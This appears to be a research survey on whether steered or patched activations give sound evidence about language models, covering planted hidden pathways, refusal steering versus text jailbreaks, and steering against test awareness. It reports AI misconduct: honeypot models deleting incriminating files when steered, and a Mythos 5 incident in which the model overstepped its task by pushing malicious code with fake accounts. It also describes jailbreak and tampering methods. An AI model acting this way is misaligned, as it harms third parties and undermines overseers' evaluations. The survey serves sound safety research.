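A patch along a single direction can succeed by combining two directions that have no effect when patched separately. Natural activations vary along the first, called the disconnected direction, but it doesn't affect later layers. A change along the second, called the dormant direction, would affect later layers, but natural activations hardly vary along it. A patch along the sum of the two takes a difference in the disconnected direction and writes part of it into the dormant one, which changes what later layers compute.

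Their smallest example is a network that turns an input $x$ into the activation $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals $x$. Patching from the input 5 into a run on the input 1, along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output to $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Because 5 is also the network's normal output for the input 5, the patch seems to have found where the network stores its input, even though it left unchanged the third number, which normally carries the input to the output. No input produces (3, 2, 1), because the second number is zero for every input.

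Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, using the sentences about Mary and John. They used DAS to look for a direction that represents which name comes first, then measured how much a patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the average preference reversed.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
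|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that later layers ignore, and replacing the whole activation doesn't produce the effect. The result in the residual stream has neither problem. The MLP has plenty of room for directions that later layers ignore, because at least 2,304 of its 3,072 dimensions don't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which cannot contain any learned information about names. They expect misleading directions in any MLP located between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and recommend patching the residual stream instead.

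In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations generally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good explanation can have a disconnected part too. They demonstrate this with the third number in the small network, which both sides accept as the genuine route. When they removed the disconnected part of this direction and patched from 5 into 1, the output was only 1.8, so the patch kept 20% of its effect and failed the test.

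That calculation depends on scaling. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line through the remaining direction, which means rescaling that direction to length one, and the output is then 5 again. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment. The example is too small for the test to distinguish the two directions, because the network has only one output and removing the disconnected part leaves both pointing the same way.

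The objections to the language-model experiments are stronger. The MLP patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find any structure. Their own DAS direction in the residual stream had the intended effect 70% of the time. They also point out that a patch can halve the model's preference without changing its answer, for instance by moving the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues expect this training to produce a direction that only returns the other fact's answer.

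Makelov and colleagues had argued that shifting about half of the preference from one MLP is a significant effect, because circuits often spread a signal over several components. They had also conceded that there is no agreed definition of a true mechanistic explanation. Their best evidence is the result with random weights, which shows that optimisation can find an effective direction where the network has learned nothing relevant. It remained unclear how often this misleads researchers in practice, since nobody had an independent way to tell which successes were genuine.

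### Hidden pathways with a known answer

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by planting hidden pathways in language models themselves. They used GPT-2 Small, Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5 7B. In one task, the model chose "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, the gender task, it continued sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

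Each planted unit measures the input $x$ of a later MLP along a direction $u$:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b)$$

The threshold $b$ is slightly above the highest value that any test prompt produces, just as 1.5 is above every natural value of $y$ in the toy model. The unit is therefore silent on all the prompts, and the model's decisions on them stay the same. An intervention may push the value past the threshold, and the unit then affects the answer. Each modified model had 24 such units, in one of four designs:

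- Silent pathways are new units that write directly towards an answer.
- Hijacked pathways drive an existing neuron that strongly affects the answer.
- Distributed pathways spread this drive over 64 neurons.
- In-range pathways spread it over 128 neurons and keep each one within its natural range, so that only the combination of values is unnatural.

The researchers can switch the planted units off and repeat any intervention. An intervention that produces the intended answer only with the units on is a wrong-mechanism success. Across 928 configurations, Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions, including full activation patches, difference-of-means vectors at various strengths and several versions of DAS.

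They first tested whether distance from natural activations at the site reveals wrong-mechanism successes. One measure was the distance from the altered activation to the nearest natural one. Another was the local-PCA distance, which is the distance from the altered activation to a flat surface fitted to its nearest natural activations. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one (0.5 is chance).

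On the gender task, both measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, below chance for every model and kind of pathway. Successes through a planted pathway were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, while the model's own mechanism often requires a larger one. Reversing the measures would not give a reliable test either, because on the verb task they scored from 0.20 to 0.62 depending on the model.

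When Liu and Chen included failed interventions, the nearest-neighbour distance did better than chance at identifying interventions in which planted units supplied most of the decision. It did not help among successful interventions, which are the ones researchers base mechanism claims on.

Two more elaborate site checks gave inconsistent results. The first used Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction. The second, a procedure from Grant and colleagues, isolates the unnatural part of an activation, adds it to other natural activations and checks whether the output changes. Its scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

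These results are a problem for *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. By default, it flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from natural activations exceeds 2. It then labels the divergence pernicious if the patch has at least 10% of the effect being studied, and harmless otherwise. This rule would label a patch pernicious even if it worked through the right mechanism, as long as the activation was far from natural ones. It would also fail to flag a patch that worked through the wrong mechanism if the activation was close to natural ones.

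### Testing the computation downstream

Liu and Chen propose looking at what happens after the intervention. Their method, Hidden-Pathway Contribution or HPC, has three steps:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron at the final token, separately for each answer. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1% at either end.
2. Repeat the intervention, but clamp every later neuron to its range for the answer that the intervention produced. Values outside the range move to its nearest end.
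3. Measure how much of the decision disappears.

Let $m$ be the difference between the scores of the two possible answers after the intervention, and $m_{\text{clamped}}$ the difference after clamping. Then

$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \operatorname{sign}(m)\,(m - m_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median of } |m| \text{ on natural prompts}}$$

If an intervention gives the new answer a lead of 4 and clamping reduces that lead to 1, the abnormal activity contributed 3. If the typical natural lead is also 3, HPC is 1. In the toy model, clamping would set $\mathrm{ReLU}(y - 1.5)$ back to zero.

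For silent, hijacked and distributed pathways, HPC identified wrong-mechanism successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 in every model. Liu and Chen treat these scores as a sanity check because these pathways push single neurons outside their natural range, which is what clamping corrects. A separate test in a small artificial network is evidence that HPC can ignore harmless divergence. When each method was set to catch 90% of pernicious cases, the distances at the site wrongly flagged 93% to nearly 100% of harmless cases, while HPC flagged none.

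In-range pathways are harder to detect. Clamping single neurons often missed them, so Liu and Chen also tried moving each later layer's activation towards similar natural activations before clamping. The table compares both versions of clamping with the local-PCA distance at the site.

| Model and task | Distance at the site | HPC | HPC with correction towards natural activations |
|---|---|---|---|
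| GPT-2, gender | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, verbs | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B, gender | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia 1.4B, verbs | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia 6.9B, gender | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 6.9B, verbs | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, gender | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, verbs | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

The correction helps considerably in the three larger models, except on Qwen's gender task, where none of the methods was reliably better than chance. That result comes from only six configurations, because interventions rarely succeeded there. Liu and Chen regard in-range pathways as an open problem.

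### Optimisation finds the shortcut

A method that searches for an effective intervention is more likely to find a hidden pathway than one that copies an activation. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with silent, hijacked or distributed pathways. On the gender task, the planted units produced most of the effect in 81% to 100% of its successes. Results varied more by model on the verb task, where the planted units produced most of the effect in at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 and 47% to 76% in Qwen.

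Restricted DAS cannot use the direction that DAS found in the unmodified model or the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most. On the gender task, it still succeeded in roughly 8% to 26% of cases, mostly through planted pathways. A researcher who looked only at the success rate might conclude that the remaining directions also represent gender.

The GPT-2 experiments tested a training penalty on unnatural activity in the later layers, whereas the penalty of Grant and colleagues applies at the intervention site. On the gender task, the penalty reduced the share of successes that depended mainly on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. It also lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. With restricted DAS, the penalty lowered the number of successes, but at least 92% of those that remained still depended mainly on planted pathways. The penalty works as long as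 the search can find the genuine pathway.

### Unmodified models

The planted pathways show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. Liu and Chen therefore ran similar interventions on the original models and measured what share of the successes had an HPC above 1. With full patches, difference-of-means vectors and unrestricted DAS, that share was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and the two Pythia models, and zero in Qwen.

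Restricted DAS was similarly clean in Pythia 6.9B. When it had to avoid only the direction of greatest variation and the known DAS direction, it succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, never with an HPC above 1. This is probably because the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions, as Wu and colleagues would expect.

Qwen was the exception. On the verb task, 49 of 154 successes of restricted DAS had an HPC above 1 when the search had to avoid the direction of greatest variation, and 47 of 155 did when it had to avoid the top four. On the gender task, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All these cases occurred at the final token and involved normally active neurons that had left their natural range. They resemble the successes through planted pathways, but nobody knows their mechanism. Clamping can also exaggerate a neuron's role if later layers react to the clamp.

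These results suggest that pernicious divergence through single neurons is rare for standard interventions on simple grammatical choices. They provide much less evidence about other routes. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through the three visible designs, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways. HPC also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it can miss pathways that run through attention or other positions. The experiments did not include refusal or long responses.

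### What a candidate input has to match

For steered states, researchers can at best hope for a near match, and that may not be enough. The closest natural activation to (1, 2) is (1, 1), but $\mathrm{ReLU}(y - 1.5)$ is 0.5 at (1, 2) and 0 at (1, 1). A researcher therefore has to run the candidate input and compare what the model computes after the site with what it computes in the steered run.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, show that a match at one site can mean little. They used prompts whose worked examples paired words with the wrong answers, then tried to restore the right behaviour. They did this either by copying in the final-token activation from a prompt with correct examples or by adding a function vector, which averages the outputs of selected attention heads over correct prompts. They tested Qwen on putting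 verbs into the past tense and Llama on translating English into Spanish, with 64 prompts each.

Shih and colleagues found that copying the correct activations at the chosen layer and every later one gave the right answer every time. They measured the other interventions against the resulting gain in the right answer's lead. Copying the activation at the chosen layer alone produced 1.4% of that gain in Qwen and slightly lowered the lead in Llama. The correct prompt produces exactly this activation, but it has almost no effect in the other prompt's run, where earlier positions still contain the wrong examples. The function vectors produced 54% and 82% of the gain, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' activations. Scaled down to a natural length, they produced less than 2%. Steering had clearly not worked by recreating the natural activation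 at that site. Shih and colleagues chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, so these figures don't show how common the pattern is.

Comparing a single site and the output can also leave several mechanisms possible. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider a component A that feeds a component B, and summarise their outputs as $a$ and $b$. Suppose that $a$ is normally 0 and that B simply copies A, so that $b = a$. Now compare two hypotheses about the output that differ only by the term

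$$a\,(b - a)$$

If a researcher patches only A, B copies the new value and the term is zero. If the researcher patches only B, the term is still zero because $a$ is 0. The two hypotheses therefore fit every single-site experiment equally well, but their predictions differ when the researcher sets both values, for example to $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, where the term is 2.

Kadu and colleagues tested real components in 185 runs on GPT-2 Small and two Qwen models, and single-site patching never completely missed the interactions they considered. But in 171 of the runs, an interaction like this one had a mean square more than ten times as large when they patched both sites together. The ambiguity may not matter in every circuit. For two connected groups of attention heads in the circuit for Mary and John, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its usual size in the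 median run.

A comparison should therefore include several later sites at once, as Geirhos and colleagues' layer-by-layer check does for images. HPC suggests a causal version. The researcher could clamp the later neurons in the steered run to their values in the candidate's run, instead of to a range from many prompts, and check whether the decision persists. In principle, this could also reveal unnatural combinations of neurons that are each within range. Liu and Chen did not test this version. It would also remove differences unrelated to the claim, such as those caused by the wording of the two prompts.

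Another option is to change what comes after the site and see whether both runs respond the same way. Shih and colleagues trained models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves. They altered the activation at one written state to represent the opposite bit, but left the text unchanged. In two versions of the task, the model then applied the next move to the altered state in 80% and 91% of test cases. Random changes of the same kind had this effect about 2% of the time. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's next state usually changed to match, which a fixed push towards one answer would not explain.

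## Safety claims that rest on altered activations

Safety researchers often alter activations to find out what a model might do rather than how it works. They want to know whether a user's prompt could get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, or whether the model would behave worse if it did not detect that it was being tested. Some also train models on altered activations, or use them to test whether a model can report its own internal states. A natural input that reproduces the altered activations would help more for some of these purposes than for others.

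### From steered refusals to text attacks

Removing the refusal direction makes a chat model answer harmful requests, and many researchers take this as a sign that its safety training is weak. When users can only type, this argument assumes that if a small internal change can switch refusal off, some text probably can too.

Mishra and colleagues checked this assumption on seven chat models with up to eight billion parameters. They sent each model 572 harmful requests, first without an attack, then with a simple text-only attack, and then while steering against refusal. One model was a version of Llama 3 8B that had gone through latent adversarial training, in which developers perturb a model's activations and train it to behave well anyway. The table gives the share of requests that each model did not refuse.

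| Model | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 49.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.1% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 8B after latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

The model in the last row is a counterexample. Steering broke its refusals almost as often as the other models', but the text attack never worked on it. The text attack worked on at least 77% of requests in the other six models, so inferring a weakness to text from the steering results would usually have been right. But steering succeeded at least 91% of the time in every model, so its success rate varied too little to identify the exception.

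The percentages are rough. Mishra and colleagues counted a response as a success if it contained none of a list of common refusal phrases, so an evasive or garbled answer could count too. Llama 3.1 8B was counted as complying with 40% of harmful requests even without an attack, so the percentages probably include some answers of that kind. The 0% comes from one simple attack, and a more thorough search might find text that works on the same model.

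An input that reproduced the steered state would support the prompt claim, but any prompt that works is enough, whatever internal state it produces.

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, defend internal attacks on different grounds. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so the worst behaviour they find is a lower bound on the model's worst possible behaviour. Che and colleagues propose attacking a model's activations and weights as well as its inputs, much as engineers design buildings for loads well above those they expect.

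Their main experiment concerned unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct to remove biology knowledge that could help someone cause harm. With eight checkpoints from each method and one published model, they had 65 models. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with eleven attacks and measured how much accuracy rose on multiple-choice biology questions. Five of the attacks used text. The other six tampered with the model:

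- Two added optimised perturbations, one to the vectors for the input tokens and one to the activations at layer 5.
- One removed the 15% of weights that seemed least important.
- One fine-tuned the model briefly on Wikipedia text, and two fine-tuned it on biology papers.

The better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, also supplied a text attack that most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. These results, which come from changing weights, are the evidence that tampering gives a conservative estimate. The success of the two perturbation attacks only correlated with that of text attacks. Correlations with the success of AISI's attack were weaker, and Che and colleagues still found clear ones only for removing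 weights and for fine-tuning on Wikipedia.

Tampering added some information. Che and colleagues used the results of four attacks at a time to predict the worst that text attacks could do to each model. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 when all four were text attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering. This modest gain makes sense because the text attacks correlated so strongly with each other (0.78 to 0.97) that one more of them adds little.

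The evidence is weaker for refusals. Che and colleagues repeated the study on nine versions of the same Llama model, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than text attacks, but they found no reliable correlation between the success of tampering and that of their own text attacks, which is unsurprising with only nine models. The success of tampering did correlate well with that of a proprietary attack that works over several turns of conversation.

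A conservative estimate can also greatly overstate the risk. The unlearning method with the best overall score lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best text attack raised it to 28%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. An evaluator who used the tampering result to predict the effect of text attacks would have expected them to recover nearly all of the lost accuracy.

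Failed tampering is reassuring about text attacks, but successful tampering is much less informative. Steering against refusal nearly always succeeds, so an evaluator seldom gets the more informative result, a failure. This reasoning does not depend on matching internal states. Che and colleagues compared the success rates of tampering and text attacks, which required running real text attacks. It is uncertain how far the relationship they found extends, because all their models derive from one Llama model and tampering results on their biology questions did not strongly predict results on a separate biology test from AISI.

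### Suppressing the signs of a test

A claim about how a model will act in deployment is harder to check, because nobody can test every situation in advance. Evaluators therefore suppress the model's recognition of tests to see how it would act in real use.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report released with the model in 2025, gives the figures for the steering experiment mentioned earlier. The main test set was 100 honeypots, invented situations that give a model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in over 80% of them and never misbehaved.

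The researchers then steered against directions that seemed to represent being tested. Some were sparse-autoencoder features, such as one for fake or suspicious content. Others were differences between the final-token activations of two short prompts, such as one stating that the assistant "is an AI undergoing testing" and another that it is talking to a user. Every vector made the model mention testing less. Most produced misaligned actions at rates of 1–5% or not at all, and none exceeded 8–9%. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same situations without steering.

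Any strong disturbance might make a model behave badly, so the researchers also steered along ten random features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. The random features reduced the talk of testing less and produced no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that the effect depends on the direction of steering. The evidence is stronger for the feature vectors than for the prompt-pair vectors, which Anthropic did not scale to a common length. The researchers also set the steering strength by hand to make the effects as visible as possible without ruining the text, and left out garbled transcripts. The 8–9% is therefore the largest effect they could find, not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in use.

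The effect also varied with the test. On 50 prompts that tempt the model to sabotage research, steering raised the rate of misaligned actions from zero to a few per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's rate was above 40%. On a test about financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to steering, and with some steering vectors it behaved worse than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots.

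One transcript shows how hard these results are to interpret. With its recognition of testing suppressed, the model did its routine work and then deleted the incriminating files without reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic notes that this lack of reasoning is unusual when the model misbehaves without steering. The vector may have put the model into a mode in which it takes every available action, or it may have made the model reason less well. Either would be pernicious divergence for the deployment claim. A vector might also combine recognition of tests with a tendency to behave ethically, which the researchers thought unlikely but could not rule out.

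They did one check without synthetic activations. They ran the earlier version ten times on each honeypot and looked at the runs in which it had not mentioned a test. How strongly the evaluation-awareness features were naturally active predicted which of these runs ended in misaligned actions slightly better than chance, even when measured on the prompt alone. The correlation is weak and could have other causes, but it comes from the unmodified model and agrees with the steering results, so it is more useful here than another steering vector would be.

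Anthropic has repeated the exercise on later models. The 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. It adds that steering might exaggerate the danger, because a model may recognise malicious users partly by checking whether it is being tested. Suppressing that check would then remove a defence that also works in deployment. Another passage, reproduced in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, reports that one vector raised misaligned behaviour above the unsteered rates of Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, while the other vectors and the random controls had much smaller effects.

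The steering may not achieve the intended internal change. According to thezvi's summary of the card, it made the model talk less about being tested but had little effect on its unspoken awareness. This matters more as unspoken awareness grows. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, has significant awareness of evaluations that is "not always verbalized". In the Claude Sonnet 5 card from the same month, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

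The most serious challenge comes from a replication by a team at AISI, which applied the method to GLM-5, an open-weight model, in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone. According to gentic.news, control vectors made from pairs of prompts unrelated to testing changed the model's behaviour as much as the evaluation-awareness vectors did. This need not contradict Anthropic's result, since the model, the scenario and the type of control were all different. But random features may be too weak a control. A vector made from two meaningful prompts unrelated to testing resembles the evaluation-awareness vector more closely, and if it has the same effect, researchers can't attribute that effect to evaluation awareness.

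### Changing the belief through the prompt

The alternative is to test the unmodified model in scenarios that it mistakes for real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built test scenarios whose transcripts the tested models could not reliably distinguish from real deployment. Behaviour in such a test is direct evidence for claims about deployment, at least in situations like those tested.

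Telling a model that the situation is real is much less reliable, as an incident in July 2026 showed. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

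AISI then replayed the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for this. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) covers the same replays and reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. The model frequently attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

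A sentence in the prompt can change what a model says about its situation without changing what it does. If a researcher steers against evaluation awareness and sees misbehaviour, then writes "this is not a test" in the prompt and sees none, the second result does not refute the first. The replays also complicate the assumption behind the steering experiments that a model behaves better when it is aware of being tested. Mythos 5 justified its attacks by saying it was in a simulation. This belief probably did not cause the attacks, since contradicting it made no difference. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

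Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but their output also more often included statements that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. An obvious next experiment would be to steer against that awareness. But if attacks then increased, the same objections would apply unless steering with unrelated control vectors left the attack rate unchanged.

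A natural input could provide better evidence if it reproduced only the relevant part of the steered state. Reproducing the whole state would be of little use, because in a honeypot it still contains the activations of a contrived story. A researcher could instead rewrite the honeypot, keeping the temptation but removing whatever looks artificial, until the unmodified model's activation along the testing direction falls to the level that steering produced. If misbehaviour rises to a similar rate, the deployment claim has support that does not depend on steering. If it stays at zero, steering probably caused the misbehaviour through some other effect, although the rewritten story might also differ in some other way that matters. Anthropic drew a similar lesson from its own experiments, which it said point "strongly to the need for more realistic evaluations".

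### Training on states that no input produces

Synthetic activations can also be useful because no known input produces them. In ordinary adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train the model to handle them, so this method cannot fix failures whose triggers nobody can find. For example, a model might behave well until a prompt contains the factors of an enormous number, and developers who don't know the factors could not write that prompt.

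Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger proposed relaxed adversarial training for this problem in the late 2010s. The adversary no longer has to produce an input. It only has to describe a set of inputs $A$, such as "prompts that contain the factors", and this description could take the form of an internal state. Training then penalises a quantity of roughly this form:

$$P(x \in A)\;\times\;P(\text{the model acts unacceptably} \mid x \in A)$$

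The first factor is the probability that such an input ever occurs. If no input could produce a given state, this factor is zero, and the model is not penalised for bad behaviour in that state. Relaxed adversarial training therefore already includes a version of the requirement for a reproducing input, but uses a probability instead of an example. Nobody can yet estimate that probability well for an arbitrary activation.

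Latent adversarial training drops the first factor and limits the size of the perturbation instead. With $h_\theta(x)$ for the activation at the chosen site, $\psi_\theta$ for the rest of the model and $y$ for the desired response, the usual objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(\psi_\theta(h_\theta(x) + \delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner search finds the perturbation $\delta$, no longer than $\varepsilon$, that most increases the loss $L$. The outer step adjusts the parameters so that the model still gives the desired response. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, argue for this method on the grounds that there are too many possible inputs to search exhaustively. The method needs neither an input that triggers the failure nor knowledge of what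 the failure is.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) gave the adversary a specific aim, such as making the model comply with a harmful request. They report better resistance to jailbreaks than a strong earlier method, with orders of magnitude less computation. They also removed backdoors (behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on) without knowing the trigger.

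These results don't need a natural input that reproduces the altered activations, because the perturbations are a training tool and the claim is that the trained model behaves better on real inputs. Researchers can test that directly. The comparison of the two Llama 3 8B models above is one such test, though it doesn't isolate the effect of the perturbations. Sheshadri and colleagues also released a control model with only ordinary refusal training, but Mishra and colleagues did not test it.

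Latent adversarial training does not always help. Che and colleagues tested an unlearning method with and without it. The best text attack raised accuracy on the biology questions by 8 percentage points without the training and 7 with it, and the best tampering attack raised it by 31 points without and 32 with. The perturbations made almost no difference, at least in their version of the method.

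A reproducing input becomes relevant if a developer wants to claim more, for instance that no input can now make the model misbehave. Every dangerous input must then produce activations within $\varepsilon$ of some activation used in training, though not every perturbed activation needs a corresponding input. This requirement is demanding because activations for unrelated texts can lie far apart, as they did in GPT-2 small, so small neighbourhoods around the training examples may miss most other texts. The inner search is also approximate and can miss the worst perturbation. Steering still succeeded 91% of the time on the trained Llama model, so many harmful states remained outside what the training covered, but this result doesn't show whether text can reach any of them.

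### Asking a model about an injected concept

Concept injection tests whether a model can report on its own internal states. Unlike a natural language autoencoder, it needs no separately trained networks. The researcher adds a vector for a concept such as bread to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, then asks whether the model notices anything unusual. If the model names the concept before writing anything about it, it cannot have got the answer from reading its own text.

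Anthropic published experiments of this kind in 2025. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about a fifth of trials, and it very rarely reported one when none had been injected. In another experiment, the researchers inserted an out-of-place word into the model's response and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually said it had not. When they had also injected the matching concept into its earlier activations, it more often said it had meant the word, which suggests that its answer drew on those activations and not only on the text.

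*Detecting the Disturbance*, the 2025 study of injected vectors mentioned earlier, attributes models' success on plain yes-or-no questions to a side effect of steering, which pushes the model towards "yes" whatever the question. The study also tested whether models could identify which of several sentences had received the injection. They did better than chance when the injection was in an early layer, which a general push towards "yes" cannot explain.

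A natural input that reproduced the activation would spoil this experiment. A natural activation is computed from the text, so the model could in principle infer its contents from the text again. A prompt that produced the same bread activation would probably be about bread, and a correct report would then show only that the model can read the prompt. Researchers can tell whether a report draws on the activation or the text only by intervening to break the link between them.

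The result applies only to injected states. The experiment supports the effect claim that a model can sometimes detect and name an injected vector. It does not establish the mechanism claim that the model can also report its ordinary thoughts, because that claim concerns natural activations and the ability might depend on the injected vector being abnormally strong. Researchers could reduce this worry by copying in activations from a real prompt about bread, or by keeping the injected component within its natural range. If detection disappeared at natural strength, the model would have been noticing a disturbance rather than reading its own state.

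## Whether a reproducing input should be required

The case for requiring a reproducing input has three premises:

1. The claim is about what the model does on inputs it could receive.
2. A synthetic activation is evidence for such a claim only if it is close enough to a state that some input produces.
3. Only an actual input can show that it is close enough.

No published paper seems to make the whole argument. Mishra and colleagues come closest, warning that mechanistic conclusions from steering may describe abnormal internal states rather than computations the model performs under ordinary prompting. Grant and colleagues write that interventions rely on the states they create being realistic for the model, an assumption researchers often leave untested. Neither group goes on to require an input that reproduces the state. The third premise and most of the replies to objections are therefore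 reconstructions of what a defender would have to say.

### Claims about the altered model

The first premise is false for some claims. Anyone can alter an open-weight model, so a developer assessing the danger of releasing one has to study altered versions. Mishra and colleagues cite Wallace and colleagues, who estimated worst-case misuse by fine-tuning open-weight models for harmful purposes. A prompt with the same effect would add nothing to that estimate. Claims of causal control can also be tested without a reproducing input. For example, counting a model's German answers directly tests the claim that adding a vector makes it answer in German.

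A defender can grant all this, because the requirement is meant for claims about the unmodified model. The practical trouble is that papers often leave it unclear which kind of claim they are making. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a remedy. The researcher first writes down the quantity that the experiment estimates, as an average score over a stated distribution of inputs $P$ and a stated distribution of interventions $Q$. In symbols:

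$$\theta(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P,\; q \sim Q}\big[S(x, q)\big]$$

Here $S(x, q)$ might be 1 if the model answers request $x$ in German after intervention $q$, and 0 if it doesn't. An effect claim is a claim about $\theta$. More trials make the estimate more precise, but they all use the altered model, so they can't measure what happens when nobody intervenes. Asiaee also showed how much a result depends on the choice of $Q$, in experiments on GPT-2 Small's circuit for the sentences about Mary and John and on networks that read handwritten digits.

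In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose a broader rule for interpretability papers that use causal language. Authors would say in the abstract whether the claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain what follows if an assumption fails. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the patch does not activate dormant parallel circuits, which is the same concern as hidden pathways.

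For their main audit, Lin and Liu searched the full texts of ten papers that they had picked themselves. Six discussed their assumptions in part, and none had a section on them. None of the 30 papers in a follow-up audit had such a section either, but the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so the main texts may have said more. The audits are weak evidence about the field as a whole, but they suggest that a reader often cannot tell whether the first premise applies.

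### Divergence that does no harm

Grant and colleagues raise the main objection to the second premise, which is that an activation can be far from every natural one and still be good evidence if the difference doesn't affect later layers. They add that nobody can list every harmless divergence, because which divergences matter depends on the claim. A researcher may even push an activation along directions that should have no effect, to check that they have none.

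A small distance is not reassuring either. In Liu and Chen's models with planted pathways, the interventions that worked through the wrong mechanism were often the closer ones. In the unmodified models, distance at the site was almost unrelated to Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), their measure of how far a decision depends on abnormal activity in later layers. The average rank correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.21, depending on the model and task.

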